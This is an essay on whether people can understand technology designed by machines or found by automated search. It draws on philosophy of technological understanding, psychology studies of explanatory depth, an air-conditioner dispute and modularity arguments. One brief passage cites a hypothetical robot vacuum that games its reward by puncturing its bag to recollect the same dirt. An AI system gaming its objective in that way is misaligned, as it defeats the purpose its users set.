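# Human understanding of technology designed by machines

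## What it means to understand a machine

Computers now design circuits, radio chips, optical instruments and programs, and some of these designs work well even though no engineer can explain how. How much this matters, and how new it is, depends on what it means to understand an artifact (an object or program made for a purpose). The phrase "nobody understands it" covers several different situations.

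A car is relatively easy to understand. The engine turns fuel into motion, the transmission carries the motion to the wheels, the brakes stop them, and someone at the manufacturer can say what nearly every bracket is for. Flint's *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on two ways of doing engineering, uses the car as its example of something people can mentally divide into subsystems, then into the parts of each subsystem, and so on. This is possible partly because many engineers shared the work, so each needed parts from the others that they could use without studying them.

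An amplifier for a radio chip can look very different. Such chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a group at Princeton that works on them, describes the classical method in a remark that MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, quotes: engineers put the circuits and electromagnetic elements together "piece by piece" so that the signal flows as they want. Sengupta's group also had an AI system design chips from scratch, with no human templates. The layout of one amplifier, Sengupta wrote, "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than like the symmetrical structures engineers are used to. Yet the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. Point to a patch of metal in that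 layout and ask what it is for, and there is no evident answer. (Looks are weak evidence, admittedly. A page of Chinese looks arbitrary to anyone who can't read it.)

### Structure, phenomenon and aim

Philosophers have written a great deal about understanding in science but much less about understanding in technology. *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025), written by two philosophers at the University of Amsterdam and published in *Synthese* in March 2026, offers an account of understanding in technology. It starts from an older idea that every artifact has a physical side and an intentional side, meaning what somebody wants it for, and then divides each side in two.

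The physical side consists of a structure, X, and a phenomenon, P, which the structure produces when it runs. The intentional side consists of a direct aim, a, which is the particular thing the artifact does for its users, and an ultimate aim, A, which is the goal they use it to pursue. The artifact is the triple ⟨X, P, a⟩. The triple excludes the ultimate aim because people can pursue the same aim with other artifacts and use the same artifact for other aims.

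Their main example is the MRI scanner. Its structure includes a superconducting magnet that polarises the protons in the patient's tissue, coils that correct unevenness in the magnetic field, and a gradient system that picks out the region to scan. These parts produce a chain of phenomena, from the field to the polarised protons, a resonance signal, and finally a digital image. The direct aim is to make medical images that meet a set standard, and the ultimate aim is to examine the inside of a body without cutting it open.

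A specialist can explain every step from the scanner's magnet to the diagnosis. The QR-code amplifier has the same four ingredients, and its makers understand most of them. They know X in full detail, since they sent the layout to be manufactured. They know a, because they asked for it. They know in general terms what P is, since the physics of electromagnetic waves in metal is long established. But they can't tell at a glance from the layout how the pieces of X lead to P.

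De Jong and De Haro describe technological understanding as the ability to see how an artifact can achieve a practical aim and to foresee what it will do when conditions change. A person who understands an umbrella sees how it keeps the rain off and expects trouble in a strong wind. Knowing facts about umbrellas is not enough unless the person can use those facts in this way.

A little experimental evidence supports treating the ability to apply knowledge as separate from knowing the facts. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained explainers taught the board game Quarto! to 104 university students who did not know it. Some explainers concentrated on how the game is built (pieces, board, rules), some on what those things are for in play (strategy and tactics), and some connected the two. Students who got the connected explanation scored higher than the rest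 on knowing how to apply what they had heard, but no higher on knowing the facts. The effect was small, with the kind of explanation accounting for about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores (p = 0.03). The result is at most a hint about machines, because they work by physics rather than by the rules of a game.

### A test for intelligibility

De Jong and De Haro borrow a test from the philosophy of science to say when a person has the ability. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, proposed a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible, and held that which theories meet it depends on the context and can change over time. In the version Henk de Regt gave in a 2017 book, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. The theory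 that a gas consists of flying molecules probably meets this criterion, because anyone who has grasped it can see without calculating that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure.

The version for artifacts replaces calculation in de Regt's criterion with operation. An artifact is intelligible to a person, in a given context, if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of running it without having to do so. An MRI scanner is intelligible to a radiologist but not to most patients, because the radiologist can tell how a change in the magnetic fields or the radio pulses will change the picture without trying every possible scan.

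This change of wording matters little for scanners but a good deal for machine-made designs. Engineers can often predict what such a device will do by simulating it on a computer, which satisfies the new clause if it is read literally. But a simulation is the kind of exact calculation that de Regt excluded. De Jong and De Haro would probably exclude it too, since they describe the ability as a skilled, qualitative judgement of how the artifact works. It seems best to keep both clauses. An engineer who can predict what a chip will do only by running a simulator has a useful forecast but does not yet understand the chip.

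In a follow-up paper, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), de Jong and De Haro turn the test into what-if questions and sort the questions by what a person is trying to do:

- Someone who operates a car should be able to say how the weather will affect its performance, and how to adjust the driving so as to stop at the lights in time.
- Someone who designs a measuring machine should be able to say what happens to its accuracy if a blue laser, with its shorter wavelength, replaces the red one.
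- Someone who devises new uses for things should be able to judge whether an artifact suits another aim, as when people saw that radar equipment could heat food and the microwave oven followed.

A person understands a machine better the more of these questions they can answer, and the more specific those questions are. A taxi driver may answer the first kind very well but not know what to do when the car breaks down.

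### Design and search

Machine-made artifacts raise a difficulty for this account, and stating it takes a few more terms.

Design, as Flint uses the word, means building an artifact step by step from parts whose behaviour the builder can explain. Someone who builds a shed knows that the timber is strong enough, won't bend and can be cut to any length, and doesn't need to know how the sawmill worked. Search means making an artifact by generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on a stated measure, called the objective. In artificial evolution, where the computer breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones, the objective is called fitness. Training a neural network is also a search. The computer scores the network on the objective, works out which small changes to the network's numbers would improve the score, makes them, and repeats the process.

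Design tends to produce modules, which are parts that interact with the rest of a system through few, well-defined connections. If a module comes with a simple and accurate account that lets other people use it without knowing how it works inside, the module and the account together form an abstraction layer. Programmers who store data in Postgres, a widely used database program, think in rows and tables, and hardly any of them could say which bits end up where in the computer's memory. Flint observes that human designers produce the part and the account together, and will reject an effective part because no simple account fits it. A search selects only by score, so its products tend to be hard to understand. Someone may work out an explanation, but only after the artifact exists.

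De Jong and De Haro hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding. This is plausible for a human engineer, because choosing a structure that will produce the right phenomenon takes reasoning about how changes in one alter the other. But a search can arrive at the structure without anybody having reasoned that way. De Jong and De Haro could reply that a search isn't design, since they say that designing takes judgement and is more than picking from predefined options. But they also define an artifact as a *designed* object, so a working amplifier that came out of a search would not be an artifact, which is odd. It is simpler to require only that somebody or something made the object for a purpose, as the definition at the start of this section does. Whether its makers understand it then has to be settled case by case. The engineers who set up a search understand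 a good deal, including the objective, the materials and the physics in the simulator, but the layout may still lack an explanation.

It would also be a mistake to treat "designed by a machine" as another way of saying "found by search". Flint wrote in 2020 that people had discovered how to automate search but not how to automate design, and this is out of date. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes three devices that the company's language model Claude designed, among them a speakerphone and a virtual pet that fits in the hand. Nobody had to correct the circuits before the prototypes would work. Anthropic had earlier trained Claude on tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs in order to run. That is ordinary engineering practice, and a datasheet is about as pure an example of an abstraction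 layer as one could ask for. Another engineer should be able to read a circuit that came about in this way, whoever or whatever drew it. (Claude itself is a neural network and so the product of a search, which makes this a case of search producing a designer.)

### Five things "nobody understands it" can mean

A person who says that nobody understands a device may be answering "no" to any of five questions.

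1. **Can anyone use it?** Somebody can get the device to do its job when they want it done.
2. **Can anyone predict it?** Somebody can foresee what it will do in conditions that nobody has tried yet, such as a hotter room or a larger input.
3. **Can anyone repair it?** When it fails, somebody can find the fault and put it right.
4. **Can anyone say what each part does?** Somebody can go through the parts and state what each contributes to the whole.
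5. **Can anyone say why this design beats others?** Somebody can give a reason why this arrangement does better than the alternatives, beyond the fact that it scored higher.

The answers often differ for the same device. Flint imagines training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers and then testing it on many lists without finding an error. Anyone can use such a network, but predicting its behaviour is harder. Every set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and someone who knows only the test results has little basis for predicting what the network will do beyond those limits. Flint would not trust the network with people's lives without first taking it apart and finding out what each piece did. The fourth question therefore matters partly because it helps answer the second, since knowing what the parts do is one of the main ways to predict behaviour that nobody has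 tested.

Repairing a machine doesn't always require detailed knowledge of its parts. A technician can replace a faulty circuit board with only a vague idea of what is on it, provided the board is a module. De Jong and De Haro make a similar point about smartphones and lifts, which the engineer who designs them must understand in more depth than the technician who repairs them. Detailed knowledge also doesn't always make repair practical. The maker of a chip may have documented every transistor on it, but no one would open the chip to repair one.

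The fifth question is the hardest, and the answer is often "no" even for human designs. De Jong and De Haro concede that engineers usually lack an overview of all the possible solutions to a design problem and settle for one that is good enough. An engineer can typically explain why the chosen design is better than the two or three others the team considered, but not why it is better than the thousands that nobody drew. A search may well have scored those thousands, but it produces only a ranking, without reasons. A "no" to the fifth question is therefore a fairly weak objection to a machine-made design, unless people could have answered "yes" for the human design it replaces.

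### One person or a whole profession

All five questions ask whether *anyone* can do something, and it matters who counts. De Jong and De Haro tie intelligibility to a typical member of some community, so the same scanner can be intelligible to radiologists and a black box to the people lying in it. The ignorance of ordinary users is therefore not what is at issue when engineers say that nobody understands a design. (Ordinary users also tend to overrate what they know about everyday devices.)

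A profession can understand a machine that no single member fully understands. Probably no one person could explain the whole of a modern car, from the chemistry of the tyres to the software that times the fuel injection. But some group of people can explain each part, and their explanations fit together, so the engineers who work on the engine can rely on what the makers of the fuel pump tell them. De Jong and De Haro's test typically concerns one person in one role, so it needs some extension to cover a profession. A reasonable version is that a profession understands an artifact if, for each what-if question that matters, one member can answer it or several can by pooling what they know. Pooling is needed because some faults arise between two parts that each work properly alone.

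Some of the understanding that people share in this way can be lost when a supplier closes or when the last engineer who knew why a valve sits where it does retires. Somebody once knew the answer, though, and a drawing or an old colleague may still supply it. When a design came out of a search, there may never have been anyone who knew. If the engineers who commissioned the QR-code amplifier can't say what a given patch of metal does, no other department has an explanation on file, and somebody would have to work it out from the finished chip.

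## What people know about the devices they use

Most people already use machines that they can't explain themselves, so an amplifier whose layout nobody can explain is less of a novelty than it sounds. They use zippers, toilets and bicycles without trouble but would struggle to say how the parts work together. Psychologists have measured this ignorance by asking people how much they understand and by testing them.

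### Rating, explaining and rating again

In well-known experiments at Yale, published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people believe they can explain how a thing works in more detail than they can. They named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that the training used the crossbow, with sample explanations for ratings of 1, 4 and 7. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next, and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that they also tried a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation,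 before a final rating.

People started out fairly confident. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that people's average first rating of their understanding of things like toilets and ballpoint pens was around the middle of the scale. They rated themselves lower after trying to write the explanations. But their ratings hardly changed when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (how to bake a cake) or the plots of films. So ordinary boastfulness doesn't explain this overconfidence well, since it should affect those ratings too.

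The difference may arise because people answer an easier question than the one they hear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a loudspeaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Someone who has used a zipper every day for thirty years may well rate their understanding of it as a 4 because they can do it up.

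Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. If some people accidentally pick a rating that is too high, their next rating will probably be lower, even without an illusion. Wilson raises this possibility and notes that nobody had tested it directly. It seems unlikely to explain much, because accidental errors go both ways. High ratings should fall and low ones should rise, leaving the average about the same. Any drop caused by regression should also have appeared in the ratings for capitals.

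In 2023, Ethan Meyers and colleagues found a result that was harder to reconcile with the original interpretation. Each participant explained one item, then re-rated their understanding of that item and five others. Ratings fell for the other five too. In later experiments, reported in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion* (2024), Meyers found that people who had tried to explain helicopters or zippers felt they knew less about speedometers. Wilson had people explain six devices and then re-rate those six along with six others. Ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices, and part of the drop remained a week later.

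Failing to explain a zipper seems unlikely to reveal a gap in what someone knows about speedometers. Meyers concludes that people notice particular gaps in their knowledge of the item they explained and, at the same time, come to feel less knowledgeable about most other things. One piece of evidence that these effects are separate comes from Meyers's use of ChatGPT to score the explanations. People's ratings of their own knowledge tended to drop more when their explanations fell further short of their first ratings, but only for the items they had explained.

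The illusion is also less consistent than the 2002 results suggested. Meyers found it for familiar film plots, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little or none. In one experiment that mixed everyday procedures with the other items, the illusion disappeared. People's ratings of their own understanding change with their mood and with the other items on the list, so testing people on a device is a better way to find out what they know about it.

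### Bicycles that would not work

*The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested what people know about the bicycle, which has few parts, all visible. Participants received an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and added the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then chose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that poor drawing would not be mistaken for poor knowledge.

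Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Some people joined the front and back wheels with a rigid piece of frame, so the rider couldn't steer. Some put the pedals where they couldn't drive the chain. The most common mistake in the drawings was to run the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

| Group | People | Made an error in drawing | Made an error in choosing |
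|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The non-experts were mostly psychology students, applicants and their parents at the University of Liverpool. Most rarely or never cycled, but nearly all had learned to. The first group rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at an average of 4.6 out of 7 before the test and still rated it 4.5 afterwards. The hint to think about function evidently did not help. Lawson attributes the second group's higher error rate largely to its having more women. Among the non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men, and experience with bicycles did not fully explain the difference.

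The third row matters most for machine-made designs. People who could look at a bicycle got most of it right, and did about as well as the enthusiasts. They had not memorized how the parts were arranged, but they could see it. Lawson suggests that people rarely bother to remember what they can find out by looking. Looking at the QR-code amplifier does not help people in the same way.

Cyclists are seldom troubled by not knowing where the chain goes, but other mistakes affect how people use a device. Lawson cites the design writer Donald Norman's example of people who turn a thermostat all the way up to warm a room quickly. They treat it like a tap, but an ordinary thermostat only sets the temperature at which the heating switches off, so the room warms no faster and ends up too hot. These people may notice their mistake when they feel hot. A fault that nobody can feel is more troublesome,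 and one such fault led to a long argument.

### One hose or two

In 2022 the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagreed about a portable air conditioner. Wentworth had found that the top-rated new model on Amazon had a single hose. He argued that this was a serious flaw, but that almost no buyers would recognise it and manufacturers therefore had no reason to fix it. The dispute interested them because Wentworth expects dangerous faults in AI systems to persist in the same way.

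Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) explains the mechanism. A portable air conditioner stands inside the room and has to move heat out of it. A two-hose unit draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it, and blows it out through the other, while separately circulating and cooling the room's air. A one-hose unit splits room air into two streams, pumps heat from one to the other, returns the cool stream to the room, and blows the hot stream out of the window. This lowers the room's pressure slightly, so outdoor air comes in through cracks and under doors, a process engineers call infiltration. On a hot day, infiltration brings warm air into the room.

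A one-hose unit still cools the room, because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that leaks in. Christiano turned this into a formula. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust temperature and the room temperature. Each unit that leaks in brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor temperature and the room temperature. The share of the cooling that infiltration undoes is therefore

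(outdoor − room) ÷ (exhaust − room).

With 90°F outdoors, 80°F in the room and exhaust at 130°F, this comes to 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. Christiano expected a loss of 25 to 30 per cent in practice. A unit that loses 25 per cent of its cooling delivers three quarters of what it could, so eliminating the loss would increase its cooling by 33 per cent. With a 30 per cent loss, the increase would be 43 per cent. He therefore predicted that a second hose would widen the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33 to 43 per cent.

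Wentworth predicted an increase of at least 50 per cent, with about 90 per cent confidence, and thought a doubling most likely. He reasoned that a one-hose unit in effect supplies the room with roughly equal amounts of cold air and outdoor air, so the room settles at a temperature halfway between the two. Removing the outdoor air would therefore double the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures.

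The published evidence seemed to favour Christiano until they looked at the test methods. The official American efficiency rating gave 80 per cent of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room, so infiltration did little harm. The Wirecutter, a product-review site, found little difference between running the same machine with one hose and with two, but it had taken temperatures only within six feet of the machine.

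So Wentworth fitted a cardboard second hose to his own machine, hung thermometers around a bedroom, and waited for a hot day. Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature:

| Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F (11.4°C) | 22.7°F (12.6°C) | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F (10.4°C) | 22.2°F (12.3°C) | 19% |

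Both men had predicted far too much. But Wentworth had also measured the room with the machine off, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool or because the room warmed up slowly. The air conditioner hadn't caused most of the gap in the table, so Wentworth compared each run with the room's temperature when the machine was off. On high fan, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data.

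They should be, because the baseline is shaky. Wentworth measured it in the evening, when the temperature outside had dropped to 82°F, but for most of the testing it had been 85 to 88°F. With the machine off, the room would probably have been warmer in the afternoon than in the evening. Both set-ups would then have cooled it by more than he calculated, and adding the same amount to 2.6 and to 5.1 lowers the ratio. If one instead subtracts the 13.1°F gap from each gap in the table, two hoses come out about 1.6 times as good as one on high fan and only about 1.3 times as good on low.

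The theoretical estimate also changed, because the exhaust in one-hose mode was only about 100°F, much cooler than Christiano had assumed. With the measured temperatures, his formula gives an improvement of 75 to 180 per cent. After further corrections for humidity and for how air leaks through a house, he and Wentworth agreed on a best estimate of a 40 per cent loss when cooling from 85°F to 70°F, which would make two hoses about two thirds better than one. That is a large difference, but less than the doubling Wentworth expected, and it rests more on calculation than on his temperature measurements.

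Wentworth argues that buyers are making a mistake. A hose sells for about $20 and the machine for $300 to $500, so he thinks almost anyone who understood the problem would pay for the extra hose. A commenter who had built and shipped consumer products, though not air conditioners, strongly disagreed. The commenter wrote that engineers argue about such improvements all the time and drop them because of box size, available parts, or a price that customers won't go above. Two-hose machines are on sale for people who want them. Another objection was that a one-hose machine with an extra hose would make a poor two-hose machine, and shoppers comparing two-hose models would pass it over.

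The same commenter argued, less convincingly, that one hose had been enough because it brought the room from an uncomfortable 73°F or so down to 66°F. The 73°F figure assumes afternoon heat outside. At the evening's outdoor temperature of 82°F, the room would have been about 69°F before anyone switched the machine on, so the test can't show how well the machine would cool a room that needed it. Christiano had a better argument on the buyers' side, that people mostly care about the room they are sitting in and not about warm air drifting into the others. He guessed that buyers overrate these machines by only about a tenth.

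Some fully informed buyers would surely still choose one hose because it is cheaper and easier to set up. But they should at least know what they are giving up, and Wentworth found no customer review of the Amazon model that mentioned warm air coming in. Two technically skilled people then needed a lot of reading, a formula and a day of measurements to estimate roughly how much the warm air matters.

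### When somebody else knows

One natural reply is that this doesn't matter, because nobody can or needs to learn how everything works, so long as specialists know. A cyclist who doesn't know where the chain goes can take the bicycle to a mechanic. Researchers quoted by the University of Illinois make the same point about medicine, where patients rely on doctors when choosing a treatment, even though doctors don't tell them everything they know. Keil has argued that shallow understanding may even be an advantage, since it leaves people's limited memory free for other things.

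Sloman and his colleague Nathaniel Rabb call this arrangement a community of knowledge. They think it helps to explain the illusion of explanatory depth because people fail to separate what they know from what others around them know. They tested the idea in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) with invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. Participants read a brief description that did not explain the phenomenon. Some also read that scientists understood it, while others read that scientists did not. All then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

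Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) describes an experiment in which 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon. The average was 2.42 when scientists understood it and 1.79 when they didn't, although participants had learned nothing that could justify the difference. A second experiment added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep their knowledge secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 for open knowledge, 1.77 for secret knowledge and 1.63 for no knowledge. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect depends on people having access to the explanation, at least in principle. Two further experiments made it less likely that participants were giving in to social pressure or mistaking the description for an explanation. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports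 the same effect in China.

These differences are small and near the bottom of the scale, and they concern invented rocks rather than household appliances. Still, they suggest that people's confidence that they understand zippers and toilets rests partly on other people's knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that search engines and AI systems will make this problem worse, because people may feel that they know whatever they can easily look up.

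Borrowing knowledge is reasonable if somebody has it and it reaches the user in some form. The air conditioner meets only the first condition. Specialists knew about infiltration. Manufacturers had discussed it with the US Department of Energy while officials were drawing up the efficiency rating, and Wentworth points to remarks suggesting that some of them doubted one-hose machines could survive in the market if the rating counted it in full. But shoppers were given only one number, from a test that mostly took place in mild conditions.

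It also matters what the specialist is supposed to know. Lawson mentions that physicists have disagreed about why a bicycle stays upright. The disagreement doesn't matter to a mechanic, who can put a chain back on without a theory of balance, or to a cyclist who only wants that done. The reply works only if someone can answer the question that has come up, whether that is how to repair the device or how it will behave on a much hotter day.

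When a design comes out of a search, as the QR-code amplifier did, there may be nobody who understands how it works, and the owner of a phone that contained one would have little reason to suspect this. People in Sloman and Rabb's experiments felt they understood a phenomenon less when they read that scientists did not understand it, but phone owners aren't told when nobody understands a component.

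## Why automatic search produces designs that are hard to read

An automatic search can produce a working device that nobody understands, because no step of the search requires anyone to understand it. The computer only has to change a candidate design and score the result.

### One cycle of a search

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks on a task simple enough to follow in full. Each network receives an image of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as an object, and the network has to detect whether both sides contain an object. Each network is a list of 129 small whole numbers that set how strongly each node affects the nodes in the next layer and how easily each node switches on.

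The search starts with 1,000 networks whose numbers are random. One cycle, or generation, then goes as follows:

1. The computer shows each network all 256 possible images and records the percentage it gets right.
2. It picks two networks at random, takes the better one as a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents.
3. It copies each parent with random changes. A copy has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection, a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and smaller chances of having any given number nudged up or down.
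4. It ranks the networks and carries the best ones into the next generation.

Clune and colleagues ran 25,000 generations.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a single candidate design. Suppose a network consists of one number, w, by which it multiplies its input. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, here −16, so a small increase in w reduces the error by about 16 times that increase. The computer increases w by a small fraction of 16, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Now w is 1.8, the output is 3.6, and the error has dropped to 5.76. The computer replaces the old w with the new one and goes on to the next example. In a large network, it finds the slopes for billions of numbers at once.

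In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) use the term "directed search" for methods like these, which work towards a stated objective. Anything the objective leaves out has no direct influence on the result, however obvious it seems to people. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt for ever.

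The score usually doesn't measure how easy a design is to understand. A network that checks the left side, checks the right side and combines the two answers gets 100 per cent, and so does a tangle of connections that happens to give the same 256 answers. Neither kind of cycle favours the first network over the second, or has a step at which the computer would take into account a written explanation of either one.

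### Building and dividing

Flint argues in *Search versus design* that human designers, unlike an automatic search, alternate between construction and factorization. Construction means fitting parts together until something works. Factorization means dividing the result into pieces that each have a simple and accurate description.

While writing a small program that sets up projects on Google's cloud service, Flint noted what he was doing every ten minutes. He spent most of the five hours building the program. But at one point he took a fiddly piece of code, which kept checking whether a project was ready until a time limit ran out, and moved it into its own function. From then on he only had to remember what the function was for. People too get into trouble when they neglect this step. Flint compares the result to a house where electricians have kept adding cables without ever removing an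 old one.

On his account, a search consists only of construction. Most possible artifacts are unwieldy, so a process that doesn't aim for comprehensible ones will produce an unwieldy one by default. He thinks that even if training began with a neatly organised network, each step would very probably move it away from the small region where such networks lie.

His sorting example shows what the dividing achieves. A simple hand-written program finds the smallest number in a list and moves it to the front, then finds the smallest of the rest and moves it to second place, and so on. After every round, the numbers already placed are in order, and no remaining number is smaller than any of them. So when the program runs out of numbers, the list is sorted. This argument holds for a list of any length.

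A trained network may give the same answers as the program in every test, but it comes without such an argument. To get one, Flint would run examples through the network, watch how each number changed, note what successive parts seemed to do, and try to fit the notes together. The programmer did the equivalent work while writing the program.

One reader of the essay thought the example unfair because Flint had supposed that a single wrong answer would kill many people, and hardly anyone should build a system like that. This reader would choose the network over a person sorting by hand if the lists in use resembled those in the tests. Flint agreed that the stakes were unrealistic but maintained that some properties of a sophisticated system have to hold every time, and that testing it from outside can't establish them. The reader's condition is also hard to meet, because every set of tests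 has a longest list and the lists in use may be longer.

Engineering by search seems to be much older than computers, and only its automation seems to be new. Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years with very little design, and doctors had a smallpox vaccine before anyone had a clear concept of a virus.

A third objection was that design doesn't guarantee readability either, since Isaac Newton could not have understood much about a pile of smartphones. Flint replied that the documentation belongs with the phone, and that Newton could have learned the background in at most thirty years, as people born today do. He claims only that design at its best gives people something they can learn from.

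### Counting the designs

Flint offers no figures for his claim that most possible artifacts are unwieldy, but a simple count seems to support it. Suppose that 1,800 bits, each a 0 or a 1, completely specify a design. (The specification of a 1990s tone detector, one of the best-known circuits found by search, was that long.) Then there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10⁵⁴².

Now choose any language for describing them, provided that each description picks out just one design. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of descriptions of 200 bits or fewer is therefore

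1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰⁰ = 2²⁰¹ − 1,

or about 3 × 10⁶⁰. No more designs than that can have such a short description, so the chance that a design picked at random has one is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸¹. The cut-off hardly matters. Even if descriptions may run to 1,700 bits, fewer than one design in 10²⁹ has one. For nearly all designs, there is no way to describe them that is much shorter than listing the bits.

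The rarity of compact designs doesn't show that a search will miss them, because a search doesn't pick designs at random with equal chances for all. In the eight-pixel task, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks. Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion of them at random, and every one performed poorly, yet their evolutionary search routinely found networks that got 93 per cent or more of the images right. It would be more useful to know how common readable designs are among those that score well and that the search can reach, which a count of the whole space doesn't give.

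The length of a description is also a poor measure of how easy it is to understand. *Search versus design* gives the example of a ring, a structure in abstract algebra. Its definition is short, but people usually need training to understand it, while they quite easily understand a collection of linked database tables that takes far longer to specify. Flint suggests measuring the length of a description in terms of the concepts a particular person already has, so a design that is simple for one reader may be incomprehensible to another.

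An explanation also doesn't have to specify everything. Someone can explain an umbrella without giving the number of threads in the cloth. Suppose an explanation of a circuit specifies 200 of its bits and shows that the other 1,600 make no difference. That explanation fits 2¹⁶⁰⁰ designs. With up to 2²⁰¹ explanations available, the count no longer rules out a short explanation for every design in the space, though it doesn't show that there is one either. So the argument establishes only that most designs have no short complete description. Flint's claim that most are unwieldy is a good deal stronger, though it may well be true.

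### Organs and bacteria

Natural selection is also a search, and it has produced many things that people can take apart and partly understand. Animals have bones that hold them up, muscles that pull on the bones, and a tube that food passes through. One reader of Flint's essay remarked that someone who knew only that evolution had built animals from trillions of microscopic machines might expect to open one up and find nothing recognisable.

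John Wentworth's *Book Review* of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon begins by describing a talk by another biologist, who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans." The speaker thought that living things were opaque for the same reason. Wentworth agreed at the time, but later changed his mind, in large part because of Alon's book.

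Alon's evidence includes a map of how genes in the bacterium *E. coli* switch one another on and off, with 424 nodes and 519 connections. In the map, 40 genes regulate themselves, compared with about 1.2 expected if the connections were random. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which one gene controls a second and both control a third, compared with about 1.7 expected. Such a loop can filter out brief signals. If the third gene turns on only when both of the others are active, a brief signal ends before enough of the second gene's protein has built up, so only a lasting signal turns on the third.

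Textbooks presumably give the most space to mechanisms that researchers have managed to understand, so their examples may make biology look tidier than it is. The counts of small patterns are less open to this objection because they cover the whole mapped network. They show that selection repeatedly produced a few of these patterns, though the network as a whole may still be hard to follow.

### Two watchmakers

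In a 1962 paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a general reason why complex things should have separable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Whenever one of them puts down an unfinished assembly to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, and finally the watch, which makes 111 small assemblies in all. Simon calculated that, with a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time either of them adds a part, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch (quoted in Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware*, 2016).

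The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, works it out exactly. Let p be the chance of an interruption and Sₖ the average number of steps it takes to complete an assembly of k parts. To add the last part, a watchmaker must first assemble the other k − 1 and then add one more without interruption, and this takes 1 ÷ (1 − p) tries on average. So

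Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ + 1) ÷ (1 − p), with S₀ = 0,

which works out as

Sₖ = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) ÷ p.

Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps to make a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group of ten, or 1,174 for all 111 groups, so Tempus takes 1,973 times as long. Simon had in effect counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average number lost when the telephone rings, but about nine attempts in ten succeed and take ten steps.

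The parable's point is the same whether the factor is 2,000 or 4,000. However, the parable is limited by its assumption that unfinished work falls apart. This is reasonable for living things, which have to assemble themselves under constant disturbance. A computer running a search stores every candidate whole and loses nothing when interrupted, so it doesn't need to build in groups as Hora does. Even Hora's groups of ten gears only have to hold together when he puts them down, and they needn't have a function that anyone could name.

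Saltzer mentions delegation as a second advantage of hierarchy. Nobody could name every computer on the internet from one office, so whoever manages the names ending in "edu" lets MIT name its own machines. Delegation is also part of why a car has separable parts. But it doesn't lead an automatic search to produce modules, because the computer changes and scores each candidate as a whole.

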